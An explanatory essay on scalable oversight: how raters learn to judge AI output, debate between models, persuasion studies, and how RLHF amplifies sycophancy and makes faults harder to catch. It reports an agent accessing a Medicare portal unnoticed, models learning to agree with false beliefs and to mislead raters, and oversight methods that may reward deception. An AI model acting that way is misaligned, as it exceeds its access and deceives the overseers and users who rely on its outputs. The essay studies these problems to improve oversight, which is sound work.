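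Hogarth calls a learning environment wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. A kind environment gives people accurate, plentiful feedback on cases that resemble those they will judge later.

The simplest problem is delayed feedback. Kahneman and Klein note that finance professionals and intelligence analysts may get good feedback on short-term judgments, while news of their long-term failures comes late and is hard to interpret. Their short-term success can then make them overconfident about their long-term judgments. Companies can also discover AI incidents late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until August. A reviewer who approved such an agent's work could keep approving similar work for two months without any sign that something was wrong.

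A second problem is that people often learn the outcomes only of the cases someone accepted. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed this in 1978. An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected candidates would have performed.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs are sound, and a rater approves 600 of them at random. About 480 of the approved outputs will work, and the rater may take this 80% success rate as evidence of good judgment. They also never learn that about 320 of the 400 outputs they rejected were sound. A skilled rater who approved 600 outputs might see 570 of them work. But neither rater can tell how much of their success comes from skill without knowing that 80% of all outputs are sound.

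Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981), in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, concluded that incomplete feedback may keep doctors ordering chest X-rays inefficiently. A doctor who X-rays only patients with a certain symptom will find pneumonia mostly in people with that symptom, which makes the symptom look like a better guide to pneumonia than it is.

One bad experience can have a similar effect. Hogarth and colleagues describe managers who abandon a new process after early trouble and so never find out whether it would have worked. A reviewer who once approved an agent's database change that deleted customer records may reject every such change afterwards, and so won't find out if the next version of the agent handles databases well.

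The third problem is that a decision can change the outcome, as it did with the typhoid patients. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of new employees who do well partly because the company assigns them excellent mentors, which makes the hiring test look more accurate than it is. Similarly, if a reviewer of AI output calls a program risky, an engineer may rewrite it before release. If the new version works, that doesn't show whether the warning was right.

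As with overrides, the organisation also has to check a random sample of what the reviewers rejected, because collecting more outcomes of the same kind won't fix selective or self-fulfilling feedback.

### What raters of AI output find out

The usefulness of ordinary experience depends on the type of output a rater judges.

| Work | What the rater can learn | When | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
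| Code with automatic tests | Whether it passes | Within minutes | Faults the tests don't cover |
| Forecasts | Whether the event happened | On a known date | Little, if the question was precise |
| Advice on a long-term decision | How things turned out | Months later | Whether different advice would have worked better |
| Research nobody repeats | Other people's opinion of it | Perhaps years later | Whether the result is true |

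Code with tests comes closest to a kind environment, but only for the faults that the tests detect. Reviewers also have to judge the code before seeing the results, because approving a program they already know passes gives them no practice at predicting whether code works. A company could ask reviewers for the probability that a program will pass, then run the tests and show them the result straight away.

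Forecasts are good for calibration training because the outcome doesn't depend on the rater's opinion. Short-term questions are much better for this than long-term ones because they give raters more outcomes to learn from. Kahneman and Klein also think long-range political events are close to unpredictable.

Advice may also fail to meet the first condition, regular cues. If an AI system recommends that a company enter a new market, the result will also depend on competitors, interest rates and how well the company carries out the plan, so it may not match the quality of the recommendation. A rater who sees a dozen such cases in a year won't have enough evidence to separate the effect of the advice from luck.

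When nobody repeats a study, the rater may only ever learn whether others liked the paper. Citation counts don't help much, as the NeurIPS results showed. Raters can still get clear feedback on parts of the work, such as whether a calculation is correct or a cited source exists, but success on those parts doesn't show that they can recognise a true conclusion. Fractionated expertise could be particularly misleading here, because a rater who gets good feedback on the arithmetic may become just as confident about the experiment's design.

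### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Experienced people can also be wrong about their own work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers, who had contributed to their projects for about five years on average, supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one.

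| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' prediction beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers had hardly changed their minds after finishing the tasks. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, so they could see how long it took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. METR could make that comparison across the whole set of tasks because of random assignment, but no individual developer could make it from experience.

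The slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 39%, and the tools are now old. METR revised its position in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). In a follow-up that began in August 2025, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

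METR considered the new figures unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most on the missing tasks, so the figures may understate its benefit. METR's own experiment was producing selective feedback, and METR decided to redesign it.

The 2025 slowdown therefore can't be used to infer the effect of current tools. The developers' misjudgment is a separate finding, because it comes from comparing their estimates with the times measured in the same trial. It is a good reason to distrust a reviewer's claim that a model judge saves time or catches more errors, unless someone has measured the effect.

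### Substitutes for missing outcomes

When raters wouldn't otherwise learn whether their verdicts were right, an organisation can give them feedback, most quickly by planting errors in the work they check. The earlier test used planted errors to measure raters, but they can also train raters if the organisation reveals each answer soon after the verdict. It then needs a separate set of items that raters haven't seen to measure them, because they may remember the ones they learned from.

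Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people who usually get certain probability problems wrong answered them quite accurately after watching a simulation produce many outcomes. Those problems had a known structure that a computer could simulate. Flaws in AI outputs are harder to imitate, so the result supports the general idea of creating kind environments more than it supports using any particular set of planted errors.

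Experts can also re-examine a random sample of ordinary outputs and explain what the rater missed. This gives the rater feedback on natural errors, including kinds nobody thought to plant. But if the experts all overlook the same kind of fault, the rater will learn to overlook it too. Experts should also say whether each correction concerns a fact or a standard. Otherwise, a rater trained by one of the three psychiatrists might learn that a missing disclaimer is an error, even though another would have accepted the answer.

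In a delayed audit, a company checks what happened to old outputs, such as whether programs from six months ago caused faults or needed repairs. The audit should include rejected programs and compare the outcomes with the probabilities and reasons raters recorded at the time, since people who know how a case ended may misremember how sure they were. Audits come too late to teach raters much about individual programs, but they can show that a whole class of verdicts was wrong.

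Skilled raters can sometimes pass on what they have learned. The nurses who recognised infections early couldn't at first explain how they did it. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and found a range of cues. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses. A company could similarly interview the reviewers who catch the most natural faults, but it should test each cue before teaching it, since people often can't explain their judgments accurately.

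### Whether the training carries over

There is good reason to doubt that skill gained on planted errors will fully transfer. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to state better-calibrated probabilities, and the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training, so what looks like successful training in a company may partly be good recruitment.

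A 1981 review of calibration research, summarised in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), found that training helps only to a limited extent and that overconfidence grows as tasks get harder. If natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones, raters trained on planted errors may be overconfident on ordinary outputs. For example, a rater might learn to say 85% on planted items and be right 85% of the time, then keep saying 85% on ordinary outputs but be right only 65% of the time. Their Brier score on the ordinary outputs would be 0.27, which is worse than if they had said 50% every time.

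Training can also distort raters' expectations about how common errors are. Suppose half the training items contain a fault, and a rater flags 75% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones. In training, 88% of their flags are right. If only 5% of ordinary outputs are faulty, the same rater's flags are right just 28% of the time, even though their ability hasn't changed. A rater who is still 88% confident in each flag will be overconfident, much like the doctors who overestimated pneumonia. The company can use many faulty items for practice, but should then train raters' confidence on a set with a realistic share of them.

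Replacing the model creates another mismatch between training and practice. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager whose selection test used to work, but the applicants have changed because the local university lowered its admission standards. Raters face a similar change when a developer releases a new model. They may have learned that the old model's wrong answers were usually short or vague. If the new model makes its mistakes in long, precise answers, that experience will make them worse at the job.

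A company can test for both kinds of transfer with a small experiment. It would randomly assign half its raters to receive feedback on planted items while the other half judged the same items without feedback. Both groups would then judge new outputs without being told which ones contained faults. The results might look like this:

| Faults in the final test | Caught without feedback | Caught with feedback |
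|---|---|---|
| New planted faults | 50% | 75% |
| Natural faults from the same model | 40% | 50% |
| Natural faults from the next model | 35% | 36% |

In this invented example, the training works well on planted faults, but less than half of the gain carries over to natural faults and almost none to the next model. A company that tested only on planted faults would badly overestimate the training's value. It should also measure how often each group flags outputs that have no faults, in case the training has only made raters more suspicious.

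The natural faults have to come from sources other than the raters in the experiment, such as bug reports, delayed audits and specialists' checks of random outputs. The company would also need many of them, because detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with reasonable confidence takes nearly 400 judgments of faulty outputs in each group, and more if a few raters make most of the judgments.

If the gain disappears with the next model, the raters probably learned cues specific to the old one. Repeating the training for every release could help, but each new set of practice items takes time to make. It may be better to spend more of the training on checks that stay just as useful when a new model's mistakes look different, such as running the program on an empty file or opening each cited source.

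## Judging answers from a system that knows more than the judge

Feedback can improve a rater's judgment only if somebody can work out what the rater got wrong. As models improve, raters will more often face answers they couldn't have produced and can't fully follow. People have long had this problem with human experts. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

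### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to choose between experts who disagree. You can try to settle the issue yourself, or you can judge how reliable each expert is. The first is unpromising because the experts know so much more. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the second approach and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

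1. the arguments the experts give
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including formal credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their past record

All five can also be applied to a language model, with mixed results.

A novice usually can't check an expert's technical premises or tell whether they support the conclusion, but can still watch two experts argue. If one rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman is wary of treating quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Language models reply quickly and smoothly even when they are wrong, so a rater should ignore speed and smoothness.

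**Agreement.** Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Suppose an adviser who is right 80% of the time calls a claim true. That multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so even odds become an 80% chance. If a second adviser agrees, the odds are multiplied again by

chance of agreeing when the first is right / chance of agreeing when the first is wrong.

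When a second adviser agrees with an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, the new chance depends on the ratio of how often the adviser agrees with right answers to how often it agrees with wrong ones. For an independent adviser that is also 80% accurate, the ratio is 4, and agreement raises the chance to 94%. For an adviser that always agrees, the ratio is 1, and the chance stays at 80%. A second model that repeats 90% of the first model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones raises the chance only to 84%. The nine model judges that were worth about two votes also repeated each other's errors.

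Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions are sometimes worth something. If followers checked a guru's record before joining, their number is some evidence that the record is good. Asking a second model doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because the second model didn't choose to follow the first.

**Credentials.** Goldman treats a degree as another form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. The closest equivalent for a model is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A person who passes a surgery exam has usually learned much more than the exam covered. A model's score is weaker evidence of what it can do beyond the test, because its strengths and weaknesses may not go together as a surgeon's do.

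**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model has no financial interests of its own, but its developer has a stake in any test results it publishes. Training on human approval may also bias the model towards answers that please the rater.

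Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Non-experts may be able to check a claim later even if they can't judge it when it is made. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such claims right must know something. A good record is especially convincing when there are many possible answers, as in repairing air conditioners, because guessing would not keep succeeding.

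A model's track record is much easier to collect than a human expert's. Jurors can't look up an expert witness's past predictions, but a developer can give a model a thousand old questions in an afternoon. However, the record covers only one version of the model and only questions whose answers somebody has since learned. It may be weak evidence of how reliable the model is on the questions people most want its help with.

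### Experts in court

American courts have to decide which experts a jury may hear. Goldman explains that from 1923 to 1993 the test was whether the principle behind the testimony was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider four criteria, none of them necessary or sufficient: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, and whether the field accepts it.

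Peer review and general acceptance let a judge rely on other experts, but the criteria of testability and error rate require the judge to understand some science. In 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 state court judges. Most supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of testability and only 4% of error rates.

The survey tested whether judges understood the criteria, not whether they admitted the right experts. Still, it suggests that an organisation that gives its raters sound criteria also has to check that they can apply them. For AI, the most useful of the four criteria is probably the error rate, because a rater who knows that a model gets one in five contract questions wrong has a reason to keep checking after reading a convincing answer.

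The legal scholar Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that people without scientific training may have no rational way to choose between scientists who disagree, and that this is unfair to the parties whose case depends on the choice. Such people may rely instead on demeanour, meaning how the witness comes across. Goldman reports Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay high prices for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems. Lawyers can hire the scientist who sounds most trustworthy. A developer who trains a model on raters' preferences may similarly reward the model for sounding trustworthy.

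### The early success of people working with models

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get reliable answers from a model that was better than they were at the task but sometimes wrong. Recchia and colleagues describe this design, called sandwiching, as testing oversight methods with a model that outperforms unaided people but not experts. Participants who could question the model in a chat before answering did better than either people or the model alone. They said that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information had helped.

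Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts, with less encouraging results. On general knowledge questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

This is a reason to doubt that cross-examination explains the participants' success. It doesn't show that questioning the model made them do worse, because harder questions probably led to longer chats. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

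This strategy works well with a mediocre model. Suppose a judge is sure of the answer to 30% of the questions and right on 95% of those. If the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, their combined accuracy is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.81.

With better models, the gain disappears:

| Model alone | Judge answers what they know, model answers the rest |
|---|---|
| 75% | 81% |
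| 95% | 95% |
| 98% | 97% |

The judge helps only when more accurate than the model on the questions the judge feels sure of. Those are often easy questions, on which the model is probably also better than usual. If the 75% model is right on 95% of them, the judge adds nothing even now. On the other 70% of questions, the judge accepts whatever the model says, so the strategy gives no protection against the model's errors.

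This can't explain everything Bowman and colleagues found. In a second task, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, so they had little knowledge of their own. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between chat length and accuracy on that task.

### Twenty minutes of research

Two biases could make people accept a model's wrong answers. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

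Recchia and colleagues looked for these biases in an experiment with 106 British freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

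The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who received its research questions finished with 73% accuracy, and the others with 74%. Sixteen hours of research per person therefore produced no better results than accepting all of the model's answers would have.

Participants also became more confident in the model's wrong answers after researching them. Careful research can reasonably raise confidence in some wrong answers while lowering average confidence across all of them. Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 questions, and research contradicts 10 of the 25 wrong answers and none of the right ones. Of the remaining 90 answers, 75 are right, so a researcher who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence in an answer from 75% to 83%, even though 15 of the 90 are wrong. Confidence in the 10 contradicted answers should fall to zero. A careful researcher's average confidence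 across all 25 wrong answers would therefore fall from 75% to 50%.

In the experiment, the average rose. Participants were either missing contradictory evidence or giving too much weight to evidence that fitted, and their written explanations support both possibilities. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed" the model's wrong answer and concluded that it had to be correct. The research helped a little, because participants moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

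The research questions may have failed because most of them were unlikely to help non-experts find the truth. An expert reviewed the six questions the model suggested for each of its twelve wrong answers and judged 39% of them, on average, likely to help. Among those the model had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%. A better model might write better questions, but a model that can't identify where its answer went wrong is poorly suited to directing the search.

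GPT-4 is now old, and the participants were not specialists. Recchia and colleagues say little can be learned from their results about stronger methods. The experiment still gives reason for caution about any process in which raters see the model's answer before they start their own research.

### Debate between models

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to counter these biases by giving the judge a case for each side. Two copies of a model argue for different answers over several rounds, each trying to expose mistakes in the other's case, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. If developers train the debaters on the verdicts, each learns to make arguments that withstand criticism.

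Debate depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. Suppose one model claims that a 300-page contract lets the buyer cancel at any time. The judge can't read the whole contract, but the other model can point to a sentence on page 212 that rules this out, so the judge needs to check only that sentence. Debate should therefore work best when the judge can settle the argument by checking something small, and worse when both sides rely on technical claims that the judge can't assess.

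The early results fit this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters had a source text that the judges couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2024), using weaker models as judges, also tried tasks without a hidden text. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly on those tasks.

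Debaters who have read a text hidden from the judge can simply pass on the information in it. Judging a system with deeper expertise is harder, because the judge may have all the relevant facts and still not understand them.

Two newer studies used human judges and did not hide a text from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they consulted a single AI adviser.

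Carro and colleagues asked people about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. One group was given a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and another was given a single adviser. About half the participants in each group started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the single-adviser group.

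The second study is weaker evidence than the first figure suggests. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so random guessing the second time would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. We can infer from the percentages that the group had about 92 judges, so the 95% confidence interval for its final accuracy of 57.6% is roughly 47% to 68%. The debate may well have helped, but we can't rule out that the judges' final accuracy was close to chance.

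Combining judges seemed to help more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. This supports the earlier advice to collect separate verdicts first.

Judgments made with more confidence were also right more often. Across the single-judge and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgments made after reading a debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident, so an organisation that accepted only those would need another way to decide most questions.

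Replacing the human judges with weaker models gave mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall could be due to chance, but a developer could not have predicted the direction of either change from the model's starting accuracy.

### What to compare debate with

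Most of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The result depends heavily on how the adviser gets that answer. In the standard version, the experimenters assign an answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser picks the answer it considers right.

Suppose that judges who read debates reject 60% of wrong answers and also reject 10% of right ones. We can compare them with someone who accepts every answer from a single adviser:

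| Adviser | Accepting everything | Judging with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned the wrong answer half the time | 50% | 75% |
| Picks its own answer and is right 90% of the time | 90% | 87% |

The judges are equally skilled in both rows. Debate looks excellent in the first comparison and slightly harmful in the second.

Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI, since people rarely ask a chatbot to defend a randomly chosen answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method with human judges had beaten open consultancy from a leading model. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, a model on its own was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it scored 69%, and people who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the study, adds that the two-sided arguments improved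 accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

That last result is a reason to compare false approval rates as well as accuracy. In the second row of the table, debate reduces the false approval rate from 100% to 40%. If approving one wrong answer does as much damage as ten unnecessary rejections, debate is clearly better despite its lower accuracy. The assigned version is useful for measuring false approvals because it produces as many wrong answers as right ones. An experiment with a model that is 98% accurate would need thousands of questions to produce enough errors.

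Wrong answers that a model is told to defend may be easier for a judge to catch than the model's real mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for answers they believe. The best test would therefore use questions that the model really gets wrong, and report the judge's accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

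*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how much an oversight method rewards a truthful model over a deceptive one. This matters if the judge's verdicts will be used to train the model, because a method can make the judge more accurate and still reward deception.

Results with today's models may also not hold for stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight methods across four games. Debate was the most successful at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method became less successful as the system grew stronger.

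### Style and persuasion

A judge can miss a weak argument even when a debate exposes it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, who read debates about detective stories and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. Some rewrites gave the judge a strong first impression, and others added length, logical fallacies or professional jargon. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong.

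Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so 8.6 points is an estimate for manipulation tested in advance. This shouldn't reassure developers, because a model trained on debate verdicts would also, in effect, try many styles and keep those that work.

Only 30% of the judges who saw a rewritten debate could say which side had the manipulated speeches. Of those who could, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence, such as objects at the scene, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave an explanation. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help, but careful readers may just be more likely to mention it.

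Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the study used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. An organisation can avoid this problem by showing each debate to some judges in one order and to others in the reverse order, as Carro and colleagues did.

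Models are also more persuasive than most of the people judges are used to hearing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The AI systems moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

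The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

The policy questions had no correct answer, so these experiments don't measure how easily a model can persuade people of something false. They do suggest that raters shouldn't treat the number of supporting facts as a sign of truth, since a model can produce more facts than anyone has time to check. An organisation could limit the length of each argument to what its raters can verify. Carro and colleagues allowed debaters 100 words per turn, mainly to keep judges' attention. The drawback of a limit is that a true answer sometimes needs a long explanation.

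### Combining ratings by confidence

An organisation can divide the questions between a person and a model instead of asking the person to judge the model's case. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this for fact-checking AI outputs. They combined human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence, which was more accurate than using either alone.

A simple way to combine AI and human ratings is to accept the AI's rating when its confidence is high and use the person's rating otherwise. Suppose an AI is confident about 80 of 100 claims and right on 76 of them. On the other 20, the AI is right on 12 and a person is right on 14. The AI alone gets 88 right, and the combination gets 90. If the person were right on only 11 of the 20, the combination would get 87, which is worse than the AI alone. So the method helps only if the person is more accurate than the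 AI on the claims where the AI is unsure. It does not correct claims on which the AI is confident and wrong.

Jain and colleagues also gave people an AI fact-checking assistant, which improved their accuracy. But people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits Recchia's finding that participants became more confident in wrong answers they had already seen. Raters should therefore record a verdict before they see the assistant's, though they can look at the evidence it finds for both sides first.

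*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a follow-up on more varied tasks, found much smaller gains. Combining the ratings raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Human and AI errors overlapped heavily. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added at most 8.9 points. Different errors also help only if there is a way to exploit them, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out, and the method captured only about a twentieth of the possible gain.

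Before paying for a combined system, an organisation should use a few hundred items with known answers to count how often a person catches what the model misses. If that almost never happens, it should spend the money on giving raters evidence or tools that the model lacks.

### Tasks that stay easier to check than to do

A judge doesn't always need to know as much as the system. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. The check works equally well when the answer comes from a system far more capable than any person. Similarly, in Goldman's repair example, people who have no idea how to fix an air conditioner can tell whether it runs after the repair.

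Many checks of this kind cover only part of what we want to know:

| Task | Easy check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a machine | See whether it runs | Whether the repair will last |
| Writing a program | Run it on chosen inputs | Faults on other inputs, or functions nobody asked for |
| Proving a theorem in formal notation | Have a computer check every step | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
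| Finding a source for a claim | Open the source and read the passage | Better sources that contradict it |
| Finding a security hole | Use it to break into a test system | Other holes |

The method in the last row is much better at confirming that a problem exists than that none does. If a model's answer is that a program has a particular security hole, an engineer can try to exploit it. If the answer is that the program has no security holes, a single example would refute it, but a failed search proves little. The same is true of claims that a plan has no serious risks or that another AI system is trustworthy. Debate could help by rewarding an opponent for finding a counterexample, but it gives false reassurance if the opponent misses one too.

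Raters have no quick way to check advice on long-term strategy, so they would have to judge the overall recommendation much as a juror judges an expert.

Organisations can sometimes change the task so that more of it is easy to check. For example, they can ask for a program with a formal proof of its most important property, or for a legal opinion that links each claim to a passage in a statute. Someone other than the model should choose what the check has to show. Otherwise, the model may prove a property that doesn't matter or cite only the passages that support its answer.

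## Judging outputs that were trained to win approval

Developers train language models on raters' approval, so the outputs raters see depend partly on which outputs they approved earlier. If a model learns what raters miss, an estimate of the raters' accuracy made before the training will be too high afterwards, even if they are just as careful.

### How training turns a bias into a habit

The process has four steps:

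1. Raters make some mistakes consistently, such as preferring answers that agree with the user.
2. The reward model imitates the raters, so it gives those answers higher scores.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever earned them the score.
4. Raters judge the new outputs, in which the faults they notice have become rarer but the faults they miss have not.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how large the effect of training can be. They define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief. Developers usually train a model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

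e^(β × score)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A higher β means a weaker penalty, so training pushes harder towards high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Raters who choose the agreeing answer over a correction 70% of the time give it a lead of 0.85 points in the reward model. If they choose it 59% of the time, the lead is 0.36 points. Training then changes how often the model agrees:

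| Training pressure (β) | Raters prefer agreement 59% of the time | Raters prefer agreement 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 26% | 37% |
| 3 | 43% | 76% |
| 5 | 61% | 95% |

With enough pressure, the model agrees with false beliefs much more consistently than the raters preferred agreement.

Training generally makes agreement more common if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average e^(β × score) than its other answers. If the starting model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

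The condition also means that average scores can mislead. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% are so persuasive that they score 4. Agreeing answers average 0.2, so light training (β = 0.5) reduces their share from 20% to 17%. But their share rises to 25% at β = 1 and 84% at β = 2, because training favours the few persuasive ones. A developer who checked only after light training would think that training was reducing agreement.

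Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate answers has a similar effect without further training. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that this changed the main model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

Raters' sensitivity can fall even when training improves the model. Suppose 100 outputs are wrong, 80 with obvious faults and 20 with hidden ones. Raters catch 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the hidden ones, so their sensitivity is 74%. Training then removes 60 of the obvious faults and none of the hidden ones. The same raters now catch 20 of the remaining 40, a sensitivity of 50%. They approve fewer wrong outputs than before (20 instead of 26), but anyone who still assumes 74% sensitivity will trust their approval too much. The problem is worse if training also creates new hidden faults.

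### Do raters really prefer agreement?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Newer evidence suggests this preference is weaker and less uniform than the usual account of sycophancy implies.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers validated users' claims in three datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, the winning answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%. The rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries.

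Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims, which raters should want. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So the bias depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

A weak preference can still matter after training. When one of two answers in HH-RLHF was more validating, raters preferred it about 59% of the time, as in the middle column of the table above. That column probably overstates the problem for HH-RLHF, because this preference was weaker on at least some kinds of false claim.

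Replacing the raters with a model judge may not help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that de-emphasised them. The researchers chose those values because they were likely to cause the problem, so an ordinary rubric may have a smaller effect.

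### What happened to 45 raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of whether ordinary training on approval makes a model's outputs harder for people to judge. Raters checked outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

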